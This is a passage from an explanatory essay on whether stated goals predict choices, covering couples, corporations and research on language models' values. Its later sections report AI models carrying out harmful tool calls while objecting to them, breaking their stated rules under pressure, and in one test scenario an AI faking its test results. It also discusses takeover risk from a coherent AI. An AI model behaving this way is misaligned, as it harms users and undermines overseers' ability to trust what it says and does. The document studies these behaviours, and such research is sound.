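where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the partners' utility functions and $\mu$ is the weight that the first partner's wishes carry. If $\mu$ never changes, this is a single utility function and the couple passes the first test. But $\mu$ can depend on prices and on who earns what. In that case the responses to prices take the form

$$S = \Sigma + u\,v^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma$ is a symmetric table of the kind an individual would produce, $v$ records how each price shifts the balance between the partners, and $u$ records how their purchases respond to a shift. Prices can upset the symmetry only by way of one number, $\mu$, and this limits how the couple can depart from it. (The limit has no force with fewer than five goods, because any departure from symmetry would then fit.)

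The couples' spending didn't violate this condition or any of the others that Browning and Chiappori derived from efficiency. This is only limited evidence that the couples were efficient, because the second hypothesis allows more patterns than the first and is therefore harder to reject. The contrast between couples and single people is more informative. If the method couldn't handle real shopping, one would expect it to reject the first hypothesis for single people too.

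### What an incoherent couple loses

Suppose one partner drinks only coffee, the other drinks only tea, and whoever was paid that week decides most of the shopping.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Who was paid | Bags bought | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | Coffee drinker | 4 coffee, 1 tea | $9 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | Tea drinker | 1 coffee, 4 tea | $9 |

The couple bought the same quantities as the purchasing department did of bearings and seals, at a thousandth of the price, and their purchases fail Afriat's test for the same reason. Yet neither week's shopping was wasteful, because at each week's prices the couple could have bought more of one drink with their $9 only by buying less of the other.

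Over the fortnight, the couple wasted $6, because they could have bought the same goods for that much less by swapping the two weeks' baskets. To do that, the coffee drinker would have to accept a single bag in the week when he has the money, and trust his partner to buy him four in the week when she does. If she changed her mind, he would be three bags short.

Whether an incoherent group wastes anything depends on what it could have done instead. A couple that only ever shops at one set of prices loses nothing because of how it would shop at another. Browning and Chiappori's evidence comes from different households facing different prices, so a failed test doesn't show that any particular couple paid too much. A couple that faces both sets of prices can lose money, but may be unable to prevent the loss without a promise that both partners will keep. Maurizio Mazzocco's *Household Intertemporal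 Behaviour* (2007) tested whether American households fully commit to such bargains, and rejected the hypothesis that they do.

For a group, incoherence therefore implies inefficiency only if two further conditions hold. The same group must face the conflicting situations, or deal with a broker who can trade between them, and its members must be able to commit to a fixed balance between their interests. In Wentworth's market, that balance shifts with the traders' wealth. In the purchasing department, the broker creates the conflicting situations, and all three agents lose money on the swaps. They could avoid the loss by agreeing to refuse any contract they have already paid to leave, even if they disagree about which supplier is best.

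### A statement that 181 chief executives signed

In August 2019, many of the largest American companies appeared to change their charters. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation in which 181 of them committed themselves to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. It replaced a 1997 statement that put shareholders first.

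The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubted that much had changed. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they asked companies to say who had approved the decision to sign the statement. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said that their boards had not. They reasoned that chief executives normally take major decisions to the board, so these executives can't have expected the statement to make a major difference.

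A chief executive could answer that the statement needed no vote because it described how well the company already treated its employees and suppliers. But that would also mean that nobody expected the statement to change the company's conduct. If the board never discussed the statement, the objective it declared may also have been the chief executive's alone.

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined what more than 130 public companies that had signed the statement did over the next two years. Most still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first, including many that had revised those guidelines since signing. Most didn't mention the statement in the documents they sent to shareholders before annual meetings. They also continued to pay directors in ways that tied the directors' interests to share value.

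Apart from the directors' pay, most of this evidence compares one text with another. Guidelines and bylaws are declared objectives too, and lawyers draft them with courts and shareholders in mind. Bebchuk and Tallarita mainly found that the companies' declarations conflict and that those with legal force did not change. Finding out which declaration the companies act on requires looking at how they treat people.

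In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, first circulated in 2020, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the signatories with other firms in the same industries. They found that the signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying. The management scholar Tyler Wry found that, when the pandemic began, signatories were almost 20% more likely than similar companies to announce layoffs or furloughs.

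These comparisons call for caution, partly because large, famous companies have more sites to inspect and may attract more inspectors. Violations from before August 2019 can't show whether signing made a difference, but they are relevant to the claim that the companies already served everyone on the list. The statement also doesn't rank the groups on that list, so their relative weights, like those of the British government's five objectives, depend on what is done in practice. A company that lays off staff to protect its suppliers and shareholders serves two of the groups while harming a third, which the text doesn't forbid.

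### When talk takes the place of action

The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson offered a way to explain gaps like these between what companies say and do without treating them as failures. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), which drew on his studies of Swedish local government, he argued that organizations often face demands that no single course of action could satisfy. A council may have to please both residents who want lower taxes and residents who want better services. According to Brunsson, it can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it formally decides, and a third with what it does.

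On this account, talk compensates for action. If a council has just announced an ambitious plan to cut spending, the people who wanted cuts are less likely to press for them, which makes it easier to go on spending. A council that is cutting services has more reason to talk about how much it values them. The gap between talk and action is stable because it keeps the support of both those who want cuts and those who want services. If the organization closed the gap in either direction, it would lose the support of one group.

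A stronger safety clause in the purchasing department's charter might reassure worried customers and so let the department go on buying from Corvo for longer. If the text governed conduct, one would expect the clause to move orders towards Brisk instead. One could in principle test this by looking at what happens when an outsider changes the wording, for example when a regulator imposes a clause on some departments and not on others.

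Brunsson's explanation is harder to establish than the gap between talk and action. A council that announces cuts and doesn't make them may be using the announcement to compensate for not acting, or it may have tried to make the cuts and been blocked by its own staff. The Norwegian road projects could fit his account if the benefit-cost analyses satisfy people who want economic discipline while the roads are chosen on other grounds. But a statistical model of which roads get built can't show that anyone values the analyses for that reason. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that talk can also lead to action, because a company that announces ideals it doesn't yet meet gives its critics and employees a standard to hold it to.

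A gap between an organization's stated goals and its conduct doesn't by itself make it vulnerable to a money pump. A firm that says it cares about its suppliers but consistently maximizes profit gives a broker no inconsistency to exploit. It does risk losing credibility if someone compares its statements with its record.

### Choosing what to test

In most of these cases, an organization's past conduct predicts its next decision better than its official goal does. The Swedish civil servants are the exception, since their stated criterion predicts their choices well. This is most likely because they calculate the ratio as part of selecting projects, much as a language agent reads its goal before it acts. The same national policy has little influence on politicians, who can choose a road without regard to its ratio.

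But a record of past choices can mislead when power within a group is about to shift. If the tea drinker gets a permanent job and the coffee drinker loses his, anyone predicting from their old shopping lists will expect too much coffee. Someone who knew both partners' tastes, and knew that whoever earns decides, could roughly predict what they buy next. Similarly, in Perrow's hospitals, a shift in power from trustees to doctors should be visible in who controls the critical task before it is visible in the budget. This is a practical reason to look for the preferences behind a group's conduct, even when the group has no single set of them.

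These examples don't show how often AI systems will resemble councils or couples. The partners in a marriage had their own tastes before they met, and a council answers to voters who disagree. A single model trained on one score may have no such divisions, and whether a group of models has them depends on how people build it. But some claims about coherence are meant to hold for any system, such as the claim that a system which wastes nothing on any occasion must be acting on a single utility function. The couple with the coffee and the tea is a counterexample to that claim, whatever AI systems turn out to be like.

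## Stated and revealed preferences in language models

Researchers can compare stated preferences with choices more easily in a language model than in a road agency. They can ask a model what it values, give it thousands of choices, and ask each question without the model remembering earlier ones. They can also change one word at a time to see what difference it makes. Several groups have made this comparison since early 2025, and the results depend heavily on how they ask the questions.

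### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected choices from 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which event it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They also asked each question with the options swapped, because some models favour whichever option comes first. A model that always replied "A" would then pick each event half the time and count as indifferent between them.

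Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next. It has an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the parrot has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and another outcome has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8, the model should choose the parrot 79% of the time.

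They estimated these numbers from some pairs of outcomes and tested them on others. The predictions were better for more capable models, which were also more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a circle like the purchasing department's, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

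Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop their own value systems, some of them disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

It isn't obvious whether these choices count as words or deeds. Mazeika and colleagues inferred the rate of ten lives for one from many choices, much as an observer might infer a price from the choices of the hospital administrator Robert. But they describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences, because the model only reports which outcome it would prefer. Nothing happens when it replies "A", so a critic can say they have shown only that large models answer questionnaires consistently.

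"Utility Engineering" also asked models open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the utilities fitted to their earlier choices between two options. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the preferences don't depend entirely on having to reply "A" or "B", but naming a painting is still a stated preference.

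### Values in the abstract and in dilemmas

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared what models say about values with what they choose in detailed stories. They took 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and care, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. To get a stated ranking, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer 1,200 questions about which of two values mattered more.

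To get a revealed ranking, Chiu and colleagues gave the models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but shutting it down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled each action with the values that supported it, so choosing to report the fakery counted as a win for truthfulness over protection. Chiu and colleagues scored these wins with the Elo system used for chess players, in which a win earns more points against a highly rated opponent, and ranked the 16 values by their final ratings.

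Spearman's rank correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite ones and around 0 means unrelated ones. Both models put privacy 14th when asked about it and first in the dilemmas. Adding definitions of the values to the questions hardly changed the stated rankings, so the models hadn't simply misunderstood the values' names.

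The stated rankings predicted the models' choices poorly, but the negative correlations are too small to show that the models had a second ranking opposed to the stated one. With only 16 items, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 13-place difference for privacy alone lowers each correlation by about 0.25.

The rankings revealed by the dilemmas were more consistent than the stated rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Chiu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's revealed rankings scored 0.76 across five settings, such as healthcare and education, while its stated rankings scored 0.55 across five wordings. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63.

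But an Elo ranking isn't evidence of coherence, because the method produces ratings for any set of results. In the purchasing department's votes, each supplier wins one contest and loses one, so their ratings would stay roughly level and the department would look indifferent, although its preferences are circular. Each action in a dilemma also represents several values at once. If privacy usually supports the more cautious action, a model that always chose caution would rank privacy at the top even if it gave privacy no weight of its own.

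In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured how far models' choices depart from the principles they endorse. They wrote 23 general questions, put each in ten wordings, and paired them with scenarios. Suppose a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings but follows it in only half of the scenarios. Its absolute deviation is 0.9 minus 0.5, or 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

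Gu and colleagues also used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the general answers would predict the choices in the scenarios. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 and Gemini 0.42, and they infer that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. But they calculated both measures from the same answers. If the share of answers favouring one option falls from 90% to 50%, the divergence is 0.51, while an equal fall from 70% to 30% gives only 0.34. A model can therefore score higher just because its general answers were closer to unanimous.

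Not every deviation is a contradiction, either. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation, although the general question didn't mention sacrificing two people. Another of their examples is more troubling. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive of two possible partners when it played a man called Peter, but the richer one when it played a woman called Kate with the same looks and income. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention her sex, which was what had changed.

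### Letting the model decline

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their averages because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even when told to pick a side. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in *Mind the Gap*. They repeated Chiu and colleagues' comparison on 24 language models, but in some conditions they also let a model reply that it preferred the options equally or that the answer depends.

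When models could decline to choose between two abstract values, they declined in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When researchers force a choice, they record a preference even on questions where the model has no definite answer, and they rank it with the rest.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values, and compared the stated and revealed rankings under three protocols. They also checked whether the rankings agreed better in more capable models, using the 16 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability:

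| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Correlation of that agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| May decline | Must choose | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

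Suppose a model consistently puts truthfulness above creativity but has no view on whether learning matters more than adaptability. If it has to choose between learning and adaptability, a small change in wording may reverse its answer. If it can decline, its ranking depends only on comparisons where it has a view, and those are more likely to match its choices in the dilemmas.

The low correlations in the last row have a different cause. Many models declined to choose in most of the dilemmas too, and some of the smaller Mistral models did so in nearly all of them. This left too few choices to rank the values reliably, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that a model's words and choices conflict.

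Dropping neutral answers also makes the stated rankings less reliable. Each value is compared with 15 others, so if a model gives neutral answers to nine questions in ten, each value has an average of only 1.5 results. The totals don't show whether a neutral answer reflects indifference, a preferential gap or a habit of avoiding controversy.

The evidence that models' choices match their words more closely as they become more capable is suggestive at best. The link appeared under only one protocol. Across 16 models, the rank correlation was 0.58 and statistically significant, but the ordinary correlation was 0.42 and not significant.

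Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt and gave it the dilemmas again. If a declared objective governs what a model does, this should have made its choices match the ranking more closely. Agreement improved modestly in a few small models, but it fell in many others and fell consistently in the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues compare this with *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Andy Liu and others, 2025), in which a system prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Liu and colleagues also found that models shifted from protective values towards personal ones when they no longer had to pick between two options.

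This is evidence against the view that stated goals govern models' behaviour, but it is weaker than it first appears. A ranking of 16 values doesn't determine whether the second outweighs the third and fourth together, and most of the dilemmas set several values against several others. A model could therefore be guided by the ranking and still have no rule for choosing.

### Costs instead of principles

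A larger problem is that the "revealed" preferences in nearly all of these results are answers to written dilemmas. A model that says it would report fraud hasn't reported anyone, and it may be predicting how a well-behaved assistant would act in such a story. An economist wouldn't count someone's statement that they would buy a product as a purchase. Much of this research therefore compares preferences stated in a short questionnaire with preferences stated in a longer one.

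Some experiments ask models for decisions with definite consequences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models medical cases in which they could diagnose a disease, rule it out, or defer the decision. They separately asked each model how likely the disease was. They then used a logit model, like the one McFadden applied to freeway routes, to infer how heavily each language model's decisions penalised a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral.

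Suppose the chance of disease is 20%, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed disease and 0.5 for a deferral. The expected loss is 0.8 for diagnosing the disease and 1 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. If the loss for deferring were 0.9, the model should diagnose. Enough decisions of this kind reveal the ratios between the three losses.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to report their own costs, and checked how many decisions fitted the reported and the inferred ones:

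| Model | Fit with reported costs | Fit with inferred costs | Fit with inferred costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs had an advantage, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. But that advantage doesn't explain why the reported costs fit so poorly. The costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a quarter of the decisions, while random guesses among the three options would match a third.

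The wording of the prompt also affected the inferred costs. When the prompt included a probability, even the model's own earlier estimate, the models deferred less often, as if deferring had a higher cost. A model's choices could therefore fit one set of costs very well under each prompt, even though the costs differed between prompts.

When the prompt specified which costs to use, the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. So numerical instructions influence what a model does, but you can't tell exactly which trade-offs it is making by reading them.

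In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models in mid-2024 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with various tasks. All eight rated the human higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100. Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten past predictions from each and told them to bet $100 on the better predictor. The human and the algorithm were the better predictor equally often, but despite their ratings, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict reoffending or students' performance.

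These two results could be consistent, since only the betting question includes a track record. Someone might trust cardiologists in general and still bet against one who had just been wrong five times in ten. But several models recognised the better predictor more often when it was the algorithm. A good track record can't explain that difference, so the bets are biased regardless of how the models answer the general question about trust.

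### From a decision to an act

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) used a poker simulator, where a model's answer moves chips, to find out where models depart from their own reasoning. Wang checked whether a model's stated decision followed from its reasoning, and whether the model then carried out that decision.

When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, their action contradicted it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang also tried a program that searched the models' reasoning for phrases like "should raise". By that method, Haiku appeared to contradict itself 26.4% of the time and Gemini 22.0%. Most of these apparent contradictions were the program's errors, because it often misclassified sentences that mention more than one action, such as "I could call here, but raising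 is stronger".

The models departed from their reasoning more often at the earlier step. Suppose there are 50 chips in the pot and staying in costs 10. A player breaks even by winning 10 times in 60, or 16.7% of the time. In one hand at those odds, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and wrote a rule to raise if its chance was more than five points above break-even. It then only called, because it considered the hand marginal.

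Haiku misapplied its own rule in about 11% of decisions, and in 217 of 218 cases it played more cautiously than the rule required. Poor arithmetic would have produced mistakes in both directions. In a separate run, Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, and its error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. Nearly all the remaining errors were cautious ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in about 3% of decisions. An observer who inferred Haiku's preferences from its play would conclude that it dislikes risk, which is not part of its written rule.

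In Wang's figures for carrying out decisions, very little time separates the decision from the action, because the model writes both in the same reply. The figures don't show whether a model will act on a value it expressed in another conversation.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, seem to contradict Wang, because they conclude that reasoning often fails to align a model's actions with its values. They gave models situations in which somebody wants advice and asked which of ten values, such as security and achievement, the advice should encourage. The models then wrote the advice, either immediately or after reasoning through four steps. Another language model judged which values the advice encouraged. A perfect match would score 1, and random guessing scored about 0.3:

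| Model | Advice without reasoning | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. But the "actions" here are pieces of advice, and the scoring treats the model as neutral on any value missing from the advice. If a model's stated preference is for advice that encourages six values, but its short reply covers only three, it loses marks for the other three even though it didn't advise against them.

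The effect of reasoning was also small. Rakshit and colleagues give each of ten values one of three positions (discourage, neutral or encourage) and add up how many steps the advice is from the stated values. For GPT-4o, the total was about 3.4 steps without reasoning and 3.6 with it. This is compatible with Wang's result, because carrying out a decision a model has just written down is much easier than fitting ten values into a reply.

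### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model's utilities are goals, the model should put more effort into bringing about outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven newer models. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing.

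Each model was then told that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. It wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

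The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When asked directly for effort, the models produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time, so they were capable of doing better.

This is strong evidence against assuming that coherent choices in a questionnaire reflect goals that a model will work towards. The models may still have such goals, but they may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may put the same effort into every task unless asked for more. They weren't indifferent to every outcome, since entries that would have funded something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes without using the models' own rankings, so the drop in quality could reflect either a preference or training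 against helping with harm.

They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A preference may therefore influence what a model recommends or agrees to do without influencing how hard it tries.

Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to read an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and in larger models the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This comes closer to finding a ranking inside a model than the work of Okcu and colleagues, who inferred theirs from moves on a grid. But *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that, in a grid and a simulated shop, models encoded which actions would lead to better results without reliably using that information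 to choose, so a ranking that probes can read may have little influence on what the model does.

### Agents that object and act anyway

Agents with tools can contradict themselves more plainly, by objecting to a request and carrying it out in the same reply. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call in response to a test. In 8.6% of them, a judge found that the model took a harmful action while also refusing or raising an ethical objection. In 86.2%, the model simply complied, so its words and actions agreed.

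The contradictions were concentrated in a few models, and about half came from Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B. They made up 50.4% of the cases for Llama 4 Scout and 37.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they had no actions to compare with their words. Because the gap between words and actions varies so much between models, it is unlikely to be a general feature of language models.

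Agents' stated commitments may match their behaviour in most runs without helping to predict the exceptions. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong commitment to their rules before every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. The commitments were equally strong in the runs where the models broke their rules, so nobody could have used them to predict which runs those would be.

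Games give a better view of preferences, because different choices benefit different players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to preference questions with their choices in three social dilemmas, in which an agent can benefit itself in a way that leaves others worse off. The answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than the choices did. Part of the difference may come from imperfect decisions rather than selfish preferences. But choices in one game helped predict choices in another, which suggests that they reflect something more lasting than the wording of a single prompt.

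*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that telling a web agent about a user's values systematically changed its decisions, but the agent remained very sensitive to what the page made prominent.

### One partly settled order

Models' stated preferences change with how researchers ask about them, which is evidence against models having two stable, conflicting preference orders, one for talking and one for acting. When researchers let Llama 3.1 405B decline questions about values but still made it choose in the dilemmas, the correlation between its stated and revealed preferences rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The negative correlations that seemed to show a conflict were too small to establish one.

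The format of the questions alone can't explain language models' preferences. Fitted utilities predict new choices very well when the format stays the same, dilemmas in different settings give similar rankings, and behaviour in one game helps to predict behaviour in another.

The evidence best fits a single preference order that is only partly settled. Models have some strong preferences that show up in both their statements and their choices. On many other comparisons they have no fixed preference, and their answer depends on the wording. Haiku's caution at poker and the Llama models' objections to their own tool calls are exceptions, because the models' words and actions conflict directly. Most of the evidence for a partly settled order comes from written choices, and many of the models are now a year or more old.

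A preference order that changes with the prompt's format can pass a coherence test in every format and still leave a model open to a money pump. Suppose a hospital's system will pay a dollar to defer a diagnosis when the prompt gives no probability, and a dollar to make the diagnosis after all when the prompt repeats the system's own estimate. Its choices are consistent under each prompt, but a broker who controls the prompt can switch between the two and collect two dollars per round, while the system ends each round with the same diagnosis and no new information.

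## Whether a gap between words and deeds lowers the risk or moves it

The purchasing department's charter ranks Corvo last, yet the department sometimes orders from Corvo. In a powerful AI system, a mismatch like this might seem reassuring, since a system that doesn't keep to its own stated aims seems unlikely to carry out a long and harmful plan. But orders that contradict the charter may still follow a ranking of their own. The orders can match the charter or not, and they can be consistent with one another or not, which gives four cases:

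| | Orders follow one ranking | Orders go in a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Charter matches the orders | The charter ranks Brisk first, and the department buys from Brisk whenever it can | The charter leaves every purchase to a majority vote, and the votes go in a circle |
| Charter doesn't match the orders | The charter ranks Brisk first, but the department buys from Corvo whenever it can | The charter ranks Brisk first, but the votes go in a circle |

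A broker can pump money out of the department in both cases on the right, even though one of those charters is accurate, but not in the cases on the left. If Corvo's parts are dangerous, the most harmful department is the one that claims to prefer Brisk but always buys from Corvo, even though its orders are coherent.

An observer who sees the department choose Corvo over Ardle knows that the charter is a bad guide to its choices. But a department devoted to Corvo and one whose votes go in a circle would both make that choice. The observer learns more when Brisk and Corvo both have parts to sell, because the devoted department will stay with Corvo and the circular one will choose Brisk. Only inconsistent orders count against the idea that the department pursues a single harmful goal.

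The same caution applies to the weak correlations between language models' stated and revealed values, because a model's choices could all still serve one goal. If the pressures towards coherence that Grace describes are real, they could make a system's behaviour more consistent without making its stated goals more accurate.

### The hot mess theory

The case that incoherence lowers the risk therefore has to be about deeds. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, made it in an essay about the fear that a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips would take over the world to make more of them. He argued that such a machine would have to be *supercoherent*, pursuing one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, and they sabotage themselves and keep changing their minds. When language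 models misbehave, he observed, they do something ill-judged, which a small change to the prompt or the random seed can alter. They are almost never pursuing some other clear goal. His "hot mess theory" is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. (One person did two of these jobs.) Those ranking coherence considered how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how little the entity undermined itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell anyone his hypothesis, and nobody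 ranked both qualities. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

The survey measured opinions, and the people who ranked coherence often disagreed with one another. Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot experiment and rightly cautions that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so because we understand fewer of their actions. Similarly, a buyer who weighs price, delivery and defects will look more erratic than one who always takes the cheapest offer, even if both are consistent. The list of organizations may also be misleading, because people tend to think of famous ones. If an organization can become famous by being clever or single-minded, and those that are neither rarely make the list, the two qualities will look opposed among those listed.

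Even if the theory is right, smarter systems may still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently has an effectiveness of 8. One with 100 units that applies only 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30, so it is nearly four times as effective despite being less coherent.

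A commenter in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that the reassuring conclusion seems to need the further premise that an agent can harm another only if it plans more coherently than its victim. That premise is false, because people have wiped out many species whose behaviour was much more single-minded than human behaviour.

Sohl-Dickstein still expects incoherent AI to cause harm, though more like industrial accidents or misinformation. He thinks this harm would be less likely to take people by surprise, because developers can see incoherence at every stage of building a system, whereas a supercoherent system might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests. He also suggests watching whether intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, which would be a reason to worry more about the paperclip kind of failure.

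### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and several co-authors later looked for the same pattern in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Suppose a department needs 10 crates of bearings, and a model orders 12 on one attempt and 14 on another. The squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The model's average order is 13, which is 3 too many, so the squared bias is 9. Each order is 1 away from that average, so the variance is 1. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, in this case 10%. A model that ordered 6 crates and then 14 would have an error-incoherence of 100%, because its orders average exactly 10 and all of its error comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions,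 Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split based on the probabilities a model assigns to each option.

The experiments ran in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, mostly with at least 30 attempts at each question. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions about AI risk, including one about being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered the question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt.

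Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning, or with the number of actions they took, on every kind of task. This is partly expected, because models reason for longer on harder questions and have more chances to make mistakes. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though both were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between longer and shorter attempts.

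Larger Qwen3 models were less error-incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more error-incoherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to suggest that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to keep moving towards it reliably.

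A rise in error-incoherence can accompany an improvement in every other respect:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| New model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |
| New model, averaging six attempts | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20% |

The new model's error is a quarter of the old model's, and its answers vary less. Its error-incoherence has more than doubled only because the bias fell even faster than the variance. Anyone told that the new model was "more incoherent" would probably think it was worse than the old one.

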